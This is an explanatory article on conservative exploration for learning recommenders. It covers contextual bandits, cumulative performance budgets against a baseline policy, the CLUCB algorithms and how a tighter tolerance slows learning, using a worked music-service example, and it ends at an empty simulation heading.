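# Keeping a Learning Recommender Within Safe Bounds of a Baseline Policy

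## Recommenders that learn, and the baseline they are held to

Conservative exploration lets a recommender system learn from its users while keeping its results close to those of the system already in place. A recommender system chooses what a website or app shows each visitor, such as a playlist, a news story or a product. Most companies that try a learning recommender already have a working system, which may follow a simple rule or use a calculation from past behaviour. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) compared an online shop's learning system with a fixed, rule-based ordering of the carousels on a product page. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) compared a learning system for Spotify's home page with a mix of music and podcasts computed from each user's previous 90 days of activity.

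This existing rule is the baseline policy. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical baseline as well tested and reliable, but often not optimal. Any improvement has to come from recommendations the baseline would not have made, and nobody knows in advance which of those are better.

### How a recommender learns from its users

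Researchers usually model this kind of learning as a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to spend money on each to find out which pays best. "Contextual" means that the algorithm has some information about the user before it chooses. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the model to news stories on Yahoo's front page and divided each round into three steps. First, the algorithm observes a user and the available items, with numerical features that describe both. Next, it chooses one item and receives a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. Finally, it updates its way of choosing. Most of the difficulty arises because the user gives no feedback on the items that the page did not show.

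An invented music service illustrates these terms. Its home page has one prominent slot, like the example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026). On each visit, the service fills the slot with one playlist. The context is the listener and the circumstances of the visit, such as the time of day. The reward is 1 if the listener streams the playlist and 0 otherwise. The baseline policy picks the playlist closest to what the listener has played over the past 90 days. Listeners stream half of these recommendations, so the baseline reward is 0.5 per recommendation, or about 500 streams in 1,000 visits.

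A policy is a rule that turns a context into a recommendation, or into a set of probabilities over possible recommendations. "After 9 p.m., show calm jazz" is a policy for the music service. So is "show the baseline's playlist 95% of the time and otherwise pick a playlist at random".

The company has to decide what counts as reward, and any limit stated in terms of reward depends on that decision. Feijer and colleagues record a reward of 1 when the user streams anything from the recommended page, and they acknowledge that this captures only short-term engagement. The bandit model also assumes that a recommendation does not affect later visits. Douglas and colleagues make this assumption, and they assume that the reward follows immediately and depends only on the item in the slot. That last assumption is reasonable for a single slot but less so for a feed with several items or a social platform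 where users affect one another.

### What the learner knows, and how firmly

The learner is the algorithm that updates its recommendations from users' responses. Exploration means showing an item partly to learn about it, even though another item currently looks better. The music service is exploring if it offers jazz to a listener who has only played pop. Exploitation means showing the item that looks best on the evidence so far. A system that only exploits can stay wrong indefinitely. If the first few listeners happen to ignore the jazz playlist, the system never shows it again and so never collects the data that could correct the mistake. Exploration also has to continue after the launch period. Li and colleagues point out that editors keep adding and removing stories and that many visitors arrive with no history.

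Regret measures what a learner loses by not knowing the best choice from the start. After T recommendations it is

regret(T) = Σ (expected reward of the best item − expected reward of the item shown),

with the sum running over all T rounds. Suppose that a certain group of evening listeners would stream the jazz playlist 60% of the time, and that nothing else in the catalogue does better for them. Showing them the baseline's choice costs 0.1 in regret per visit, or 100 streams over 1,000 visits. The baseline has regret too, then, and a company that never leaves it pays that price for good. A loss against the baseline is a separate quantity. A playlist with a reward of 0.55 carries a regret of 0.05 per visit and still beats the baseline by the same amount.

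The jazz playlist's true reward is 0.6, but the learner has to estimate it from data. The confidence set contains every reward model that the observations have not ruled out, at a stated probability of error. For a single playlist and a single group of listeners, a reward model is one number and the confidence set is an interval. After 25 showings and 15 streams, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.79. After 400 showings and 240 streams, the average is still 0.6, but the interval has narrowed to between 0.55 and 0.65. The lower end of the interval, which rose from 0.41 to 0.55, is the lower confidence bound, the worst reward consistent with the confidence set.

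Real services have too many items and users to estimate the reward of each pairing separately. A common simplification, which Li and colleagues adopt, is to treat the expected reward as a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. The confidence set is then a region of possible weights, and the lower confidence bound for an item is the smallest reward that any weights in the region give it. Data on one item can now improve the estimate for another. For example, 400 showings of one jazz playlist also raise the lower bound of another that no listener has seen, if the features describe both well.

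*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) requires confidence sets that, with the stated probability, contain the true weights in every round at once. A simple 95% interval is too narrow for this because it is only right 95% of the time on any one occasion, and a service that uses its interval at each visit has thousands of chances to be misled.

The company has years of logs, so it can usually treat the baseline's reward as known. But those logs cover only items the baseline chose, so the company learns little from them about other items. The music service can be confident that the baseline's reward is 0.5 and still have almost no idea how its listeners would respond to jazz.

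The propensity of a recommendation is the probability with which the running system showed it. Suppose the music service follows the baseline on 95% of visits and otherwise draws at random from ten playlists, including the baseline's. The jazz playlist then has a propensity of 0.005, and the baseline's own choice 0.955. An analyst can correct for the rarity of jazz in the log by counting each jazz stream 200 times, and so estimate how a policy with more jazz would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it works as long as the system randomises over the relevant items and records the probabilities. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) built a Microsoft service around such estimates, described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. *Designing for the Next Click* calls offline comparison of bandit algorithms inherently infeasible because logs contain rewards only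 for actions that the deployed policy took. That is true of logs from a fixed rule, where every other item has a propensity of zero, but not in general.

### Why early exploration is expensive

A new learner has wide confidence intervals for the reward of nearly every item. Many learners explore by favouring items whose reward could be high, and an untested playlist could have a reward close to 1, given the data so far. These learners therefore recommend one untested playlist after another.

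Suppose the music service tries ten new playlists 100 times each, and their average true reward is 0.3. One of them is the jazz playlist, but most are poor. The 1,000 recommendations bring in about 300 streams, where the baseline would have brought in 500. Once the learner has found the jazz playlist, it gains 0.1 streams per visit over the baseline among the listeners who like it, so it needs 2,000 such visits to make up the 200 lost streams. The exploration is worthwhile over a year, but in the first week the recommender appears to have cut listening by 40%.

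Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager in this position who runs the learner on part of the traffic, alongside the company's current strategy, and ends the trial if losses exceed a threshold. The learner may well be on course to overtake the baseline, but to avoid being stopped first, it must explore more cautiously than it would without the threshold. Garcelon and colleagues raise the commercial concern that customers who receive unsatisfactory recommendations may leave.

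The limit on losses is stricter when the manager checks more often. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point because it needs the cash for daily operations. The permitted fraction is the tolerance, written α, here 0.1. For the music service, this means an expected total of at least 45 streams after the first 100 recommendations and at least 450 after 1,000, so later gains cannot excuse an early shortfall. Garcelon and colleagues think it more realistic that a manager checks every few days, which gives the learner some time to recover from a poor run.

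Zonlex has a simpler alternative. It could confine the learner to 10% of its traffic, much as internet companies do in A/B tests, where a random share of users gets the new version. Even if that share earned nothing, the company would stay within its limit. But Wu and colleagues note that this approach is slow when the best option is only slightly better than the next, because telling them apart takes many observations, and that stopping early gives up part of the possible gain.

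Companies can also choose where to explore. In the system that Spotify has run since March 2025, 1.5% of decisions are exploratory. Feijer and colleagues tried drawing the mix of content types uniformly at random and found that it often produced pages far from what users liked, with more negative outcomes. Drawing from a range centred on each user's past mix gave more positive examples to learn from and a better model. This suggests that some of the harm from exploration is avoidable, but it does not provide the limit on the remaining harm that a manager with a threshold needs.

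### The check between the learner and the user

A filter between the learner's choice and the page provides that ceiling. With the filter in place, each visit to the music service has five steps.

1. The learner proposes a recommendation, the candidate. At ten in the evening, for one of the listeners above, it picks the jazz playlist.
2. The filter compares the candidate with the limit that the company has set, using cautious estimates where it lacks the true values.
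3. The service shows the candidate if it passes. Otherwise it shows the fallback, usually the playlist that the baseline would have chosen.
4. The service records the context, the playlist that appeared, its propensity and the reward.
5. The learner updates its estimates, and the next visit begins.

Garcelon and colleagues describe the proposal and the check as a two-step process common to the earlier conservative algorithms, including Kazerouni and colleagues' CLUCB. The check is cautious because it replaces the candidate's unknown reward with a lower confidence bound, so the limit holds even under the worst model in the confidence set. The protection therefore depends on the confidence set containing the true model, not on the learner choosing well. It can fail if the features are badly chosen or listeners' tastes have shifted since the service gathered its data.

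Suppose that the company requires an expected reward of at least 0.45 for every recommendation. After 25 showings, the jazz playlist has a lower bound of 0.41 and the filter rejects it. After 400 showings, the bound is 0.55 and the playlist passes. But if the filter rejects the playlist every time, the service cannot show it the other 375 times and collect the evidence that would let it pass. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A workable limit must allow some recommendations that might turn out badly, or let the learner gather evidence indirectly from similar items that do pass.

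Recording the result correctly is hard. Agarwal and colleagues organise a learning system without such a filter as a loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying, and they found that logging often goes wrong. At MSN, Microsoft's news site, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the learner's choice, and typical systems would record only the editors' story. A filter overrides the learner by design, possibly on a large share of visits, so its log has to record what the learner proposed separately from what the listener saw. Rewards can also arrive seconds or days after the recommendation. If the service updates using only the rewards received so far, it favours items that people respond to quickly, including clickbait.

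### What a limit can apply to

The filter needs a quantity to check, and there are four main candidates.

- **Total reward lost** is the accumulated shortfall against the baseline since learning began, as when the music service must keep at least 450 of every 500 streams that the baseline would have earned.
- **Reward lost on one recommendation** is the shortfall on a single visit, as when every playlist must have an expected reward of at least 0.45 whatever happened on earlier visits.
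- **Departure from the baseline** is the difference between the two policies' choices regardless of reward, as when the learned policy must pick the baseline's playlist on at least 90 visits in 100.
- **Predicted harm** is the estimated probability or amount of some bad outcome other than lost reward, as when no more than one visit in 1,000 may put explicit lyrics in front of a child, and it calls for a harm threshold of its own.

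The same playlist can satisfy one of these limits and violate another. A limit on the total lets the music service recommend a doubtful playlist after enough good results, but a limit on each recommendation forbids this. A limit on departure from the baseline requires no estimate of reward, so errors in the reward model don't affect it, but it restricts good changes as much as bad ones. A playlist full of explicit songs might have a reward of 0.7 among young listeners, well above the baseline, and pass every check on reward even if it is unsuitable for them.

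## A running budget for performance below the baseline

A company that limits total losses keeps two running totals. One is the expected reward of everything the service has shown since learning began, and the other is the expected reward that the baseline would have earned on the same visits. The cumulative performance constraint requires that, after every round t,

Σ (expected reward of the item shown) ≥ (1 − α) × Σ (expected reward of the baseline's item),

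with both sums running from the first round to round t. At a tolerance of 0.1, the music service's requirement is 0.45 expected streams per visit. The performance budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. The learner may show a doubtful playlist only if the budget can absorb the possible loss.

The constraint applies to expected reward, so chance variation in recorded streams does not affect it. Even if the music service never explored, it would record fewer than 45 streams in about 14% of runs of 100 visits because listeners vary. A limit on recorded streams would count those runs as breaches. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets the limit on the reward actually received, but it assumes that the default option gives a known, constant reward.

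A fractional limit also lets the absolute loss grow with traffic. The music service may be 50 streams behind the baseline after 1,000 visits and 50,000 behind after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead caps the expected loss against a fixed baseline at an additive amount that grows only logarithmically.

### Saving up for a trial

Wu and colleagues introduced the constraint for a simple case without contexts. The baseline is one fixed option, such as Zonlex's existing landing page, and the learner chooses between it and K alternatives. Tor Lattimore, one of the coauthors, had earlier designed algorithms that met a similar requirement only at a single date fixed in advance. Those algorithms explored heavily at the start, which Zonlex could not accept.

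If the default has an expected reward of μ₀, the budget after t rounds is

budget(t) = Σ (expected reward of the option shown) − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Each time the learner shows the default, it adds αμ₀ to the budget. Showing an alternative also adds to the budget if the alternative's reward is above (1 − α)μ₀, and uses some of it up if the reward is below that. The learner estimates the budget using a lower confidence bound on each alternative's reward.

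Suppose the music service has a single default playlist with a reward of 0.5, and the jazz playlist is new. With no data on the jazz playlist, the lower bound on its reward is 0, since a listener cannot stream a playlist a negative number of times. The requirement is 0.45 streams per visit, so each baseline visit exceeds it by 0.05. A trial of the jazz playlist might get no streams and fall short by 0.45, so it takes nine baseline visits to make up for one trial. After eight, the guaranteed total including the trial would be 4.0 streams, below the 4.05 required for nine visits. After nine, it would be 4.5, which meets the requirement for ten visits, so the trial goes ahead on the tenth visit.

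For a candidate with lower bound L, the number of baseline visits needed is

((1 − α) × baseline reward − L) / (α × baseline reward).

When L is 0, the baseline reward cancels and the number of baseline visits needed is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 at a tolerance of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. A candidate with a lower bound of 0.41 uses only 0.04 of the budget, so one baseline visit is enough. A candidate with a lower bound above 0.45 needs no prior baseline visits.

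The charge of 0.45 is provisional. Each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the value of all past trials from the latest lower bounds, so the service gets part of the charge back as evidence accumulates. This takes more data than an ordinary 95% interval would suggest. In the simplest formula in the paper, the lower bound is the observed average minus √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s), where s is the number of showings and δ is the allowed probability of error. If the reward is always 0 or 1, half that margin is enough. With K = 10 new playlists and δ = 0.05, a playlist that listeners stream 60% of the time has a lower bound of 0.43 after 400 showings, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary 95% interval, and it reaches 0.45 after about 540.

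If each of those 540 trials counted as a permanent shortfall of 0.45, the service would need almost 5,000 baseline visits to offset them. With the recalculation, if the observed average stays at 0.6, the provisional shortfall peaks at about 17 streams, and about 330 baseline visits are enough.

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to show only the default until the budget could cover the worst loss that an ordinary learner might incur, and then let that learner run unchecked. Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, switches between showing the default and exploring as the budget rises and falls, and has much lower regret.

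### CLUCB, step by step

A recommender's baseline usually chooses a different item for each user. Kazerouni and colleagues extended the constraint to this case, modelling the expected reward as a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear upper confidence bound), assumes that the company knows the expected reward of the baseline's choice on each visit. When a listener arrives, the algorithm goes through five steps.

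1. **Build the confidence set.** At the start, the set contains every combination of weights up to a maximum size that the company specifies. Once there are data, CLUCB fits the weights by least squares, with a penalty on large values, and keeps all weights within a certain distance of the fit. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where past trials were informative and wide elsewhere.
2. **Find the optimistic candidate.** For each playlist, CLUCB finds the highest reward that any weights in the set would give it. The playlist with the highest such figure becomes the candidate.
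3. **Compute the worst-case total.** CLUCB adds up the features of every candidate shown so far, together with those of the present one, and finds the weights in the set that give this sum the lowest reward. It then adds the known reward from the visits on which the listener saw the baseline's playlist.
4. **Compare.** The requirement is (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned on all visits so far, including this one.
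5. **Show the candidate or the baseline's item.** If the worst-case total is at least as large as the requirement, the listener sees the candidate, and CLUCB uses the response to update the confidence set. Otherwise the listener sees the baseline's playlist, and the confidence set stays as it was.

In symbols, with θ for the weights and C for the confidence set, the candidate passes if

min over θ in C of [θ · (features of all candidates shown, plus the present one)] + Σ (baseline reward on baseline visits) ≥ (1 − α) × Σ (baseline reward on all visits).

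The minimum in step 3 uses a single set of weights for all the trials. For example, the service might have tried one fast and one slow playlist while the effect of tempo is uncertain. Each playlist's reward could be between 0.3 and 0.7, but any change in the weight on tempo that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount. Two separate lower bounds would add up to 0.6, while the joint minimum is 1.0 because no single weight on tempo makes both playlists bad.

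CLUCB is also stricter than the nine-visit example because it lets lower bounds fall below 0, which Wu and colleagues do not allow. Its confidence set may contain weights that predict a negative number of streams for an untested playlist. If the worst prediction were −1, the trial would use 1.45 streams of the budget, and the service would need 29 baseline visits to build that up. Garcelon and colleagues restore the floor of 0 for the next candidate in their algorithm.

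### Why the limit holds at every round

Kazerouni and colleagues make the ellipsoid large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights at every round.

Suppose the confidence set contains the true weights. On a visit where the candidate passes, the inequality holds for every set of weights in the confidence set, including the true ones, so the true total meets the requirement. On a visit where the candidate fails, the listener sees the baseline's playlist, which adds the baseline's full reward to the learner's total and only (1 − α) times that reward to the requirement. If the constraint held before the visit, it still holds afterwards. Both totals begin at zero, so the constraint holds from the first visit onwards.

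The company therefore accepts a single probability δ that the guarantee fails at some point. If the true weights fall outside the set, the proof gives no limit on the loss. Kazerouni and colleagues describe the result as "no worse than the baseline", which overstates it. The constraint allows the learner to fall short of the baseline by the fraction α, so with α = 0.1 the music service may stay 10% below its baseline for as long as the learner runs.

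Some companies may care more about the average over many possible runs. Wu and colleagues convert the guarantee into one on the expected total reward by tightening the tolerance slightly. The total reward cannot be negative even when the confidence bounds fail, so the expected total is at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) times the baseline's, where α′ is the tolerance that the algorithm uses. Setting α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ) makes this factor equal to 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the algorithm would use a tolerance of about 0.0999.

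### When the company does not know the baseline's reward

A company may have replaced its baseline recently, or its logs may be out of date. Kazerouni and colleagues give a second algorithm, CLUCB2, for an unknown baseline reward. On baseline visits the learner and the baseline earn the same amount, so most of that reward cancels from the two sides of the constraint. What remains is

reward of all candidates, including the present one + α × (baseline reward on baseline visits) ≥ (1 − α) × (reward the baseline would have earned on the candidates' visits).

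CLUCB2 computes a lower bound for the left side and an upper bound for the right side, and allows the candidate if the lower bound is at least the upper bound. Suppose the music service knows only that its baseline reward is between 0.48 and 0.52. Each baseline visit adds at least 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048 to the budget. A trial with a lower bound of 0 could use as much as 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468, so each trial requires ten baseline visits. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, it would require fourteen. CLUCB2 narrows this range as it runs, because it also updates its confidence set after baseline visits.

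Some of this extra caution comes from assuming that the baseline's reward is at its low figure on one side of the comparison and at its high figure on the other. Wu and colleagues avoid this for a single fixed default by collecting every appearance of its unknown reward into one term, where it is multiplied by the number of default visits minus (1 − α)t. With α = 0.1, after nine default visits and one proposed trial, this multiplier is 9 − 9 = 0. The unknown reward drops out, so nine visits are enough whatever the default earns.

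Garcelon and colleagues use the name CLUCB2 for a different algorithm, Conservative Constrained LinUCB, which assumes that the company does know the baseline's total. Their algorithm changes how the filter values past trials and which items the learner may choose from. A result for "CLUCB2" may therefore refer to either algorithm.

Both versions need rewards on an absolute scale, which some services do not have. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) covers learners that show two items and record only which one the user prefers. Each item has a hidden utility, and the probability that one item wins depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility would not change the data. A lower bound on total utility can therefore stay loose however many comparisons the service collects, and a filter that relies on it may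 keep rejecting good candidates. Deb and colleagues prove that applying CLUCB's test unchanged in this setting can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the company knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

They replace utility with a score, the probability that an item would beat the best one available. The best item itself scores 0.5. Over time, the better items of the displayed pairs must score at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.1, a round that includes the baseline's item adds at least 0.04 to the budget. A pair with a guaranteed score of 0 falls short by 0.36, so it again takes nine such rounds to offset one trial. The constraint doesn't cover the worse item of each pair, so a user may repeatedly see one poor option next to an acceptable one.

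### When the reward model is wrong

CLUCB's guarantee assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the noise is no larger than the algorithm allows. If no weights describe the listeners correctly, there are no true weights for the confidence set to contain, and the 1 − δ guarantee no longer applies. For example, the features might record a playlist's genre but not its language. After hundreds of successful trials with English-language jazz, the filter might then give a Japanese-language jazz playlist a lower bound of 0.5, although only 20% of listeners would stream it. New responses would shift the estimates, but the proof would not ensure that the worst-case total stays below the true total.

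CLUCB2, an algorithm from Garcelon and colleagues, depends less on the model. It values past trials by the rewards the service recorded, minus an allowance for luck. With δ = 0.05, 400 trials that brought in 240 streams would count as about 173. They made this change because CLUCB's bounds were often too cautious, but it also helps when the model is wrong. CLUCB2 uses the model only to value the next trial. If the model's estimate for that candidate is 0.3 too high, the true total can fall below the limit by at most 0.3 streams, provided that the allowance for luck is large enough. The disappointing result then enters the record and counts against later candidates.

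Wu and colleagues also give a version with no reward model, in which rewards may follow any sequence of values between 0 and 1. The learner may choose only when the reward already collected also covers the present round's requirement, so that even a reward of zero would not break the constraint. This is the same as the nine-visit rule, except that the service counts only what each past trial earned and so never revises its value. This version has a larger regret penalty and requires the default to earn a fixed, known reward each time. A real baseline playlist earns either 0 or 1, so the music service would have to credit it with its average reward.

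A more flexible model makes this kind of error less likely but does not rule it out. Deb and colleagues' algorithm for general utility functions still assumes that the learner can represent the true function.

### When one group bears the loss

The constraint does not control how the loss is shared among users. Suppose one visit in ten comes from people who listen to Portuguese-language music and stream nothing the learner recommends, while everyone else still streams half of what they see. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which exactly meets the requirement. If the other listeners' reward rises to 0.55, the overall average is 0.495, and the manager sees a 1% decline even though a tenth of the visits produce no streams.

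CLUCB is designed to find the playlist with the highest reward for each listener, not to produce this outcome. But reward from the majority's visits can offset losses from trials on the minority, and the trials may well be concentrated in that group. The learner has less data on a smaller group, so its estimates there are more uncertain, and an optimistic learner tends to choose uncertain items.

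Gains in some rounds can also offset losses in others. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, give an example for a learner that has to keep an expected cost below a fixed cap. If the cost alternates between ε above the cap and ε below it, the running sum of the differences never exceeds ε, although the learner breaks the limit in half the rounds. Pandit and colleagues therefore add up only the excesses, which in this example come to εT/2 over T rounds. In each round, their algorithm gives cost no weight if the estimated cost is within the cap, and otherwise just enough weight to bring it back within the cap.

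An average over contexts can stay within a cap even when some contexts exceed it, so Pandit and colleagues also analyse a cap that applies in every context, and prove the same bounds for it. The total excess can still grow, though more slowly than the number of rounds, so the bounds do not rule out breaches. In their tests on a quadrotor drone and a building, total violations were 6 to 9 times lower than with methods that allow offsetting. Choosing controllers for machines is very different from recommending playlists, so these results provide little evidence of how well the approach would protect groups of users.

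When the limit is set against a baseline, the simplest remedy is to give each group its own budget. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study a related problem in which a film platform must guarantee each content provider a minimum revenue. They point out that setting a separate minimum for each context would split the problem into independent ones that could be solved in parallel, whereas setting a minimum on the total would not. The music service could likewise keep a pair of running totals for Portuguese-language listeners and apply CLUCB's check to them. All groups could still share one reward model, so data on one group would help with another. A single probability δ would then cover every group's budget, because all the checks would use the same confidence set.

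The disadvantage is that each group's trials have to fit within that group's own budget. If Portuguese-language listeners make 100 visits a day, their budget allows at most ten trials a day of playlists with a lower bound of 0. The company also has to define the groups in advance, and losses can still concentrate within a group. Only a limit on each recommendation removes offsetting altogether.

### When the reward or the baseline is at fault

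The budget reflects only what the company measures. The explicit playlist that 70% of young listeners would stream adds 0.25 to the budget each time it is shown, as much as five baseline visits. The learner can then use this surplus for doubtful trials with other listeners. A flawed reward therefore lets the unsuitable playlist through and also weakens the filter for everyone.

Measuring and limiting harm separately from performance would help. In Pandit and colleagues' setting, each action has a cost as well as a performance measure, and good performance does not raise the cap on cost. The music service could record exposure to explicit lyrics as a cost and cap it regardless of how many streams the playlists attract. This works only for harms that the company has thought to measure.

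The baseline may also cause harm. Suppose the 90-day rule recommends explicit playlists to children because they share an account with a parent. A learner that stays within 10% of this baseline's streams satisfies the constraint, but whenever the filter rejects a candidate for one of these children, the child sees the explicit playlist. Reducing α makes this happen more often, because the service then falls back on the baseline more.

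A cap on harm that does not refer to the baseline avoids this. Pandit and colleagues' analysis assumes that some policy keeps harm below the cap by a known margin, but the company does not have to know in advance which one. However, the service may exceed the cap while it learns. Pandit and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues both note that methods that aim to prevent any breach from the first visit need an option the company already knows is safe. If the baseline does not qualify, the company has to find a different fallback before the learner starts.

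## How much a tighter constraint slows learning

A lower tolerance protects more of the baseline's reward, but it also makes the filter reject more candidates, and each rejection costs the learner a chance to try something new. Kazerouni and colleagues measure this cost by splitting CLUCB's regret into two parts:

regret ≤ (regret of ordinary learning on the visits where the candidate appears) + (number of fallbacks) × (largest baseline gap).

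The baseline gap is the expected reward of the best item minus the expected reward of the baseline's item. For example, the gap is 0.1 for the evening listeners who like the jazz playlist.

An unconstrained learner also incurs the first part of the loss. In the linear model, this part grows roughly as d√T, where d is the number of features and T the number of visits, so the loss per visit shrinks as data accumulate. CLUCB leaves its confidence set unchanged after a fallback, so the filter delays learning without distorting it. The added loss from the constraint therefore depends on the number of fallbacks.

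### Why the fallbacks stop

Let n be the number of baseline visits before the last visit on which CLUCB falls back, and let m be the number of trials, including the candidate that the filter has just rejected. The filter rejected this candidate because the budget was too small under the worst-case weights. Kazerouni and colleagues work out what this implies about n and m.

- **The baseline visits have built up a budget.** Each one added at least αr_l, where r_l is the lowest expected reward that the baseline earns on any visit.
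- **A trial can be much worse than the baseline only if its reward is very uncertain.** CLUCB proposes the playlist with the highest optimistic reward. If the confidence set contains the true weights, that figure is at least the true reward of the best playlist, which exceeds the baseline's by at least Δ_l, the smallest baseline gap on any visit.
- **The uncertainty shrinks.** Each trial narrows the confidence set in the direction of the playlist tried, so the total uncertainty over m trials grows roughly as √m.

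Leaving out logarithmic factors, these facts combine into

αr_l × n ≤ c√m − (Δ_l + αr_l) × m,

where c is proportional to the number of features and increases with the noise. The right side rises at first, because √m grows quickly when m is small. It then falls and eventually becomes negative. The left side cannot be negative, so after enough trials the filter has no further reason to reject a candidate. The peak of the right side is c²/(4(Δ_l + αr_l)), which gives

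n ≤ c² / (4 × αr_l × (Δ_l + αr_l)).

If the baseline may be nearly optimal, Δ_l is 0 and the bound grows as 1/α², so a tolerance ten times smaller allows a hundred times as many fallbacks. If the baseline is clearly worse than the best item, Δ_l is much larger than αr_l and the bound grows only as 1/α. A poor baseline requires fewer fallbacks because good trials also add to the budget. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 on every visit, reducing the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by about 14.

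A personalised baseline will probably choose the best playlist for at least some listeners. A single visit where it does so makes Δ_l zero, so the 1/α² rate is the safer assumption for a recommender, even if its baseline chooses badly for most listeners.

Theorem 5 in the preprint of Kazerouni and colleagues' paper gives a smaller number, apparently by mistake. The proof ends with a bound on αr_l × n, but the theorem gives the same bound for n without dividing by αr_l. With r_l = 0.5, the printed number is too small by a factor of 20 at a tolerance of 10% and 200 at 1%. Their regret theorem includes the missing factor but divides by Δ_l + αr_l one time too many. Garcelon and colleagues note a typo in that theorem and restate the fallback bound with the factor included.

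Even the corrected bound is useful only for showing how the number of fallbacks scales with the parameters, because its values are too large to serve as estimates. One example has ten features, weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, noise of 0.5, δ = 0.05, Δ_l = 0, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%. The full formula then allows up to about 1.3 billion fallbacks.

### The price for the music service

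The simpler setting without contexts gives more realistic figures. As before, the music service has a default playlist with a reward of 0.5. It has ten new playlists and uses the simplest lower bound from Wu and colleagues, with δ = 0.05. The table shows one of the new playlists, assuming that the learner keeps proposing it and that its observed average reward equals its true reward.

| Tolerance | Baseline visits before the first trial | Total baseline visits if listeners stream the new playlist 60% of the time | Total baseline visits if they stream it 51% of the time |
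|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 110 | 250 |
| 10% | 9 | 330 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 19 | 850 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 99 | 5,300 | 59,000 |

The wait before the first trial follows the (1 − α)/α rule and gives little idea of the total. Reducing the tolerance α from 10% to 1% makes that wait 11 times as long, but multiplies the total by 16 for the better playlist and by more than 50 for the other.

The two playlists cost about the same in lost streams, though. At a tolerance of 1%, the 5,300 baseline visits each cost 0.1 streams, or 530 in all. The 59,000 visits each cost 0.01, or 590 in all. If the gap Δ is the same on every visit, multiplying it by the fallback bound gives

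c² / (4αr_l) × Δ/(Δ + αr_l),

which is always less than c²/(4αr_l). The lost reward then grows no faster than 1/α, even where the number of fallbacks grows as 1/α². A strict limit with a nearly optimal baseline mostly costs time, since the service spends months confirming a small improvement. The combination to avoid is a baseline that is excellent for some listeners and poor for others. Kazerouni and colleagues' bound then combines the high count with the large gap.

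Not knowing the baseline's reward can slow learning further. Kazerouni and colleagues' bound for that case no longer improves when the baseline is poor, and it always grows as 1/α². The effect is much smaller for a single fixed default. Only one constant in Wu and colleagues' bound changes, from 6 to 7, and the difference was also small in their simulations.

### The part no algorithm can avoid

A better algorithm could reduce these costs, but only up to a point. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint with K alternatives will, for some set of true rewards, have an expected regret over n rounds of at least the larger of

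K/(51.5 × αμ₀) and √(Kn/51.5),

where μ₀ is the default's reward. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and it needs n to be large enough relative to K and 1/α. The second quantity is the ordinary cost of learning. The first comes from the constraint, and it doubles whenever the company halves the tolerance. With ten alternatives and a default reward of 0.5, it is about 4 at a tolerance of 10% and 39 at 1%. At 1%, it remains the larger of the two for about the first 7,800 rounds, after which ordinary learning costs more.

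Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L grows logarithmically with n. This matches the lower bound except for the logarithmic factor, so no other algorithm can have a much better worst case.

The penalty adds to the ordinary regret. With BudgetFirst, which saves up the whole budget before it starts to learn, the penalty instead multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀). For the music service, that factor is 20 at a tolerance of 10% and 200 at 1%, and the regret it multiplies keeps growing.

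Most problems are easier than the worst case. Wu and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the actual rewards. Its penalty is small when the default is close to the best option and most alternatives are clearly bad, because the learner discards the bad options after a few trials and loses little reward each time it chooses the default in the meantime.

Later work by Kazerouni and colleagues shows that the regret added by the constraint need not grow with the number of rounds, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* reaches the same conclusion for a constraint on the reward actually received. In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) calculate the necessary and sufficient budget that a learner must obtain from the baseline. As with the nine-visit rule, if learning requires a shortfall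 of at least B below the limit, and a baseline round adds only αμ₀, then the learner needs at least B/(αμ₀) baseline rounds, however it schedules them. Yang and colleagues use this reasoning to improve Wu and colleagues' lower bound and prove new ones for other problems, including linear bandits. Sharing information between items through their features can therefore reduce the added regret, but it does not remove it.

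### CLUCB in simulation

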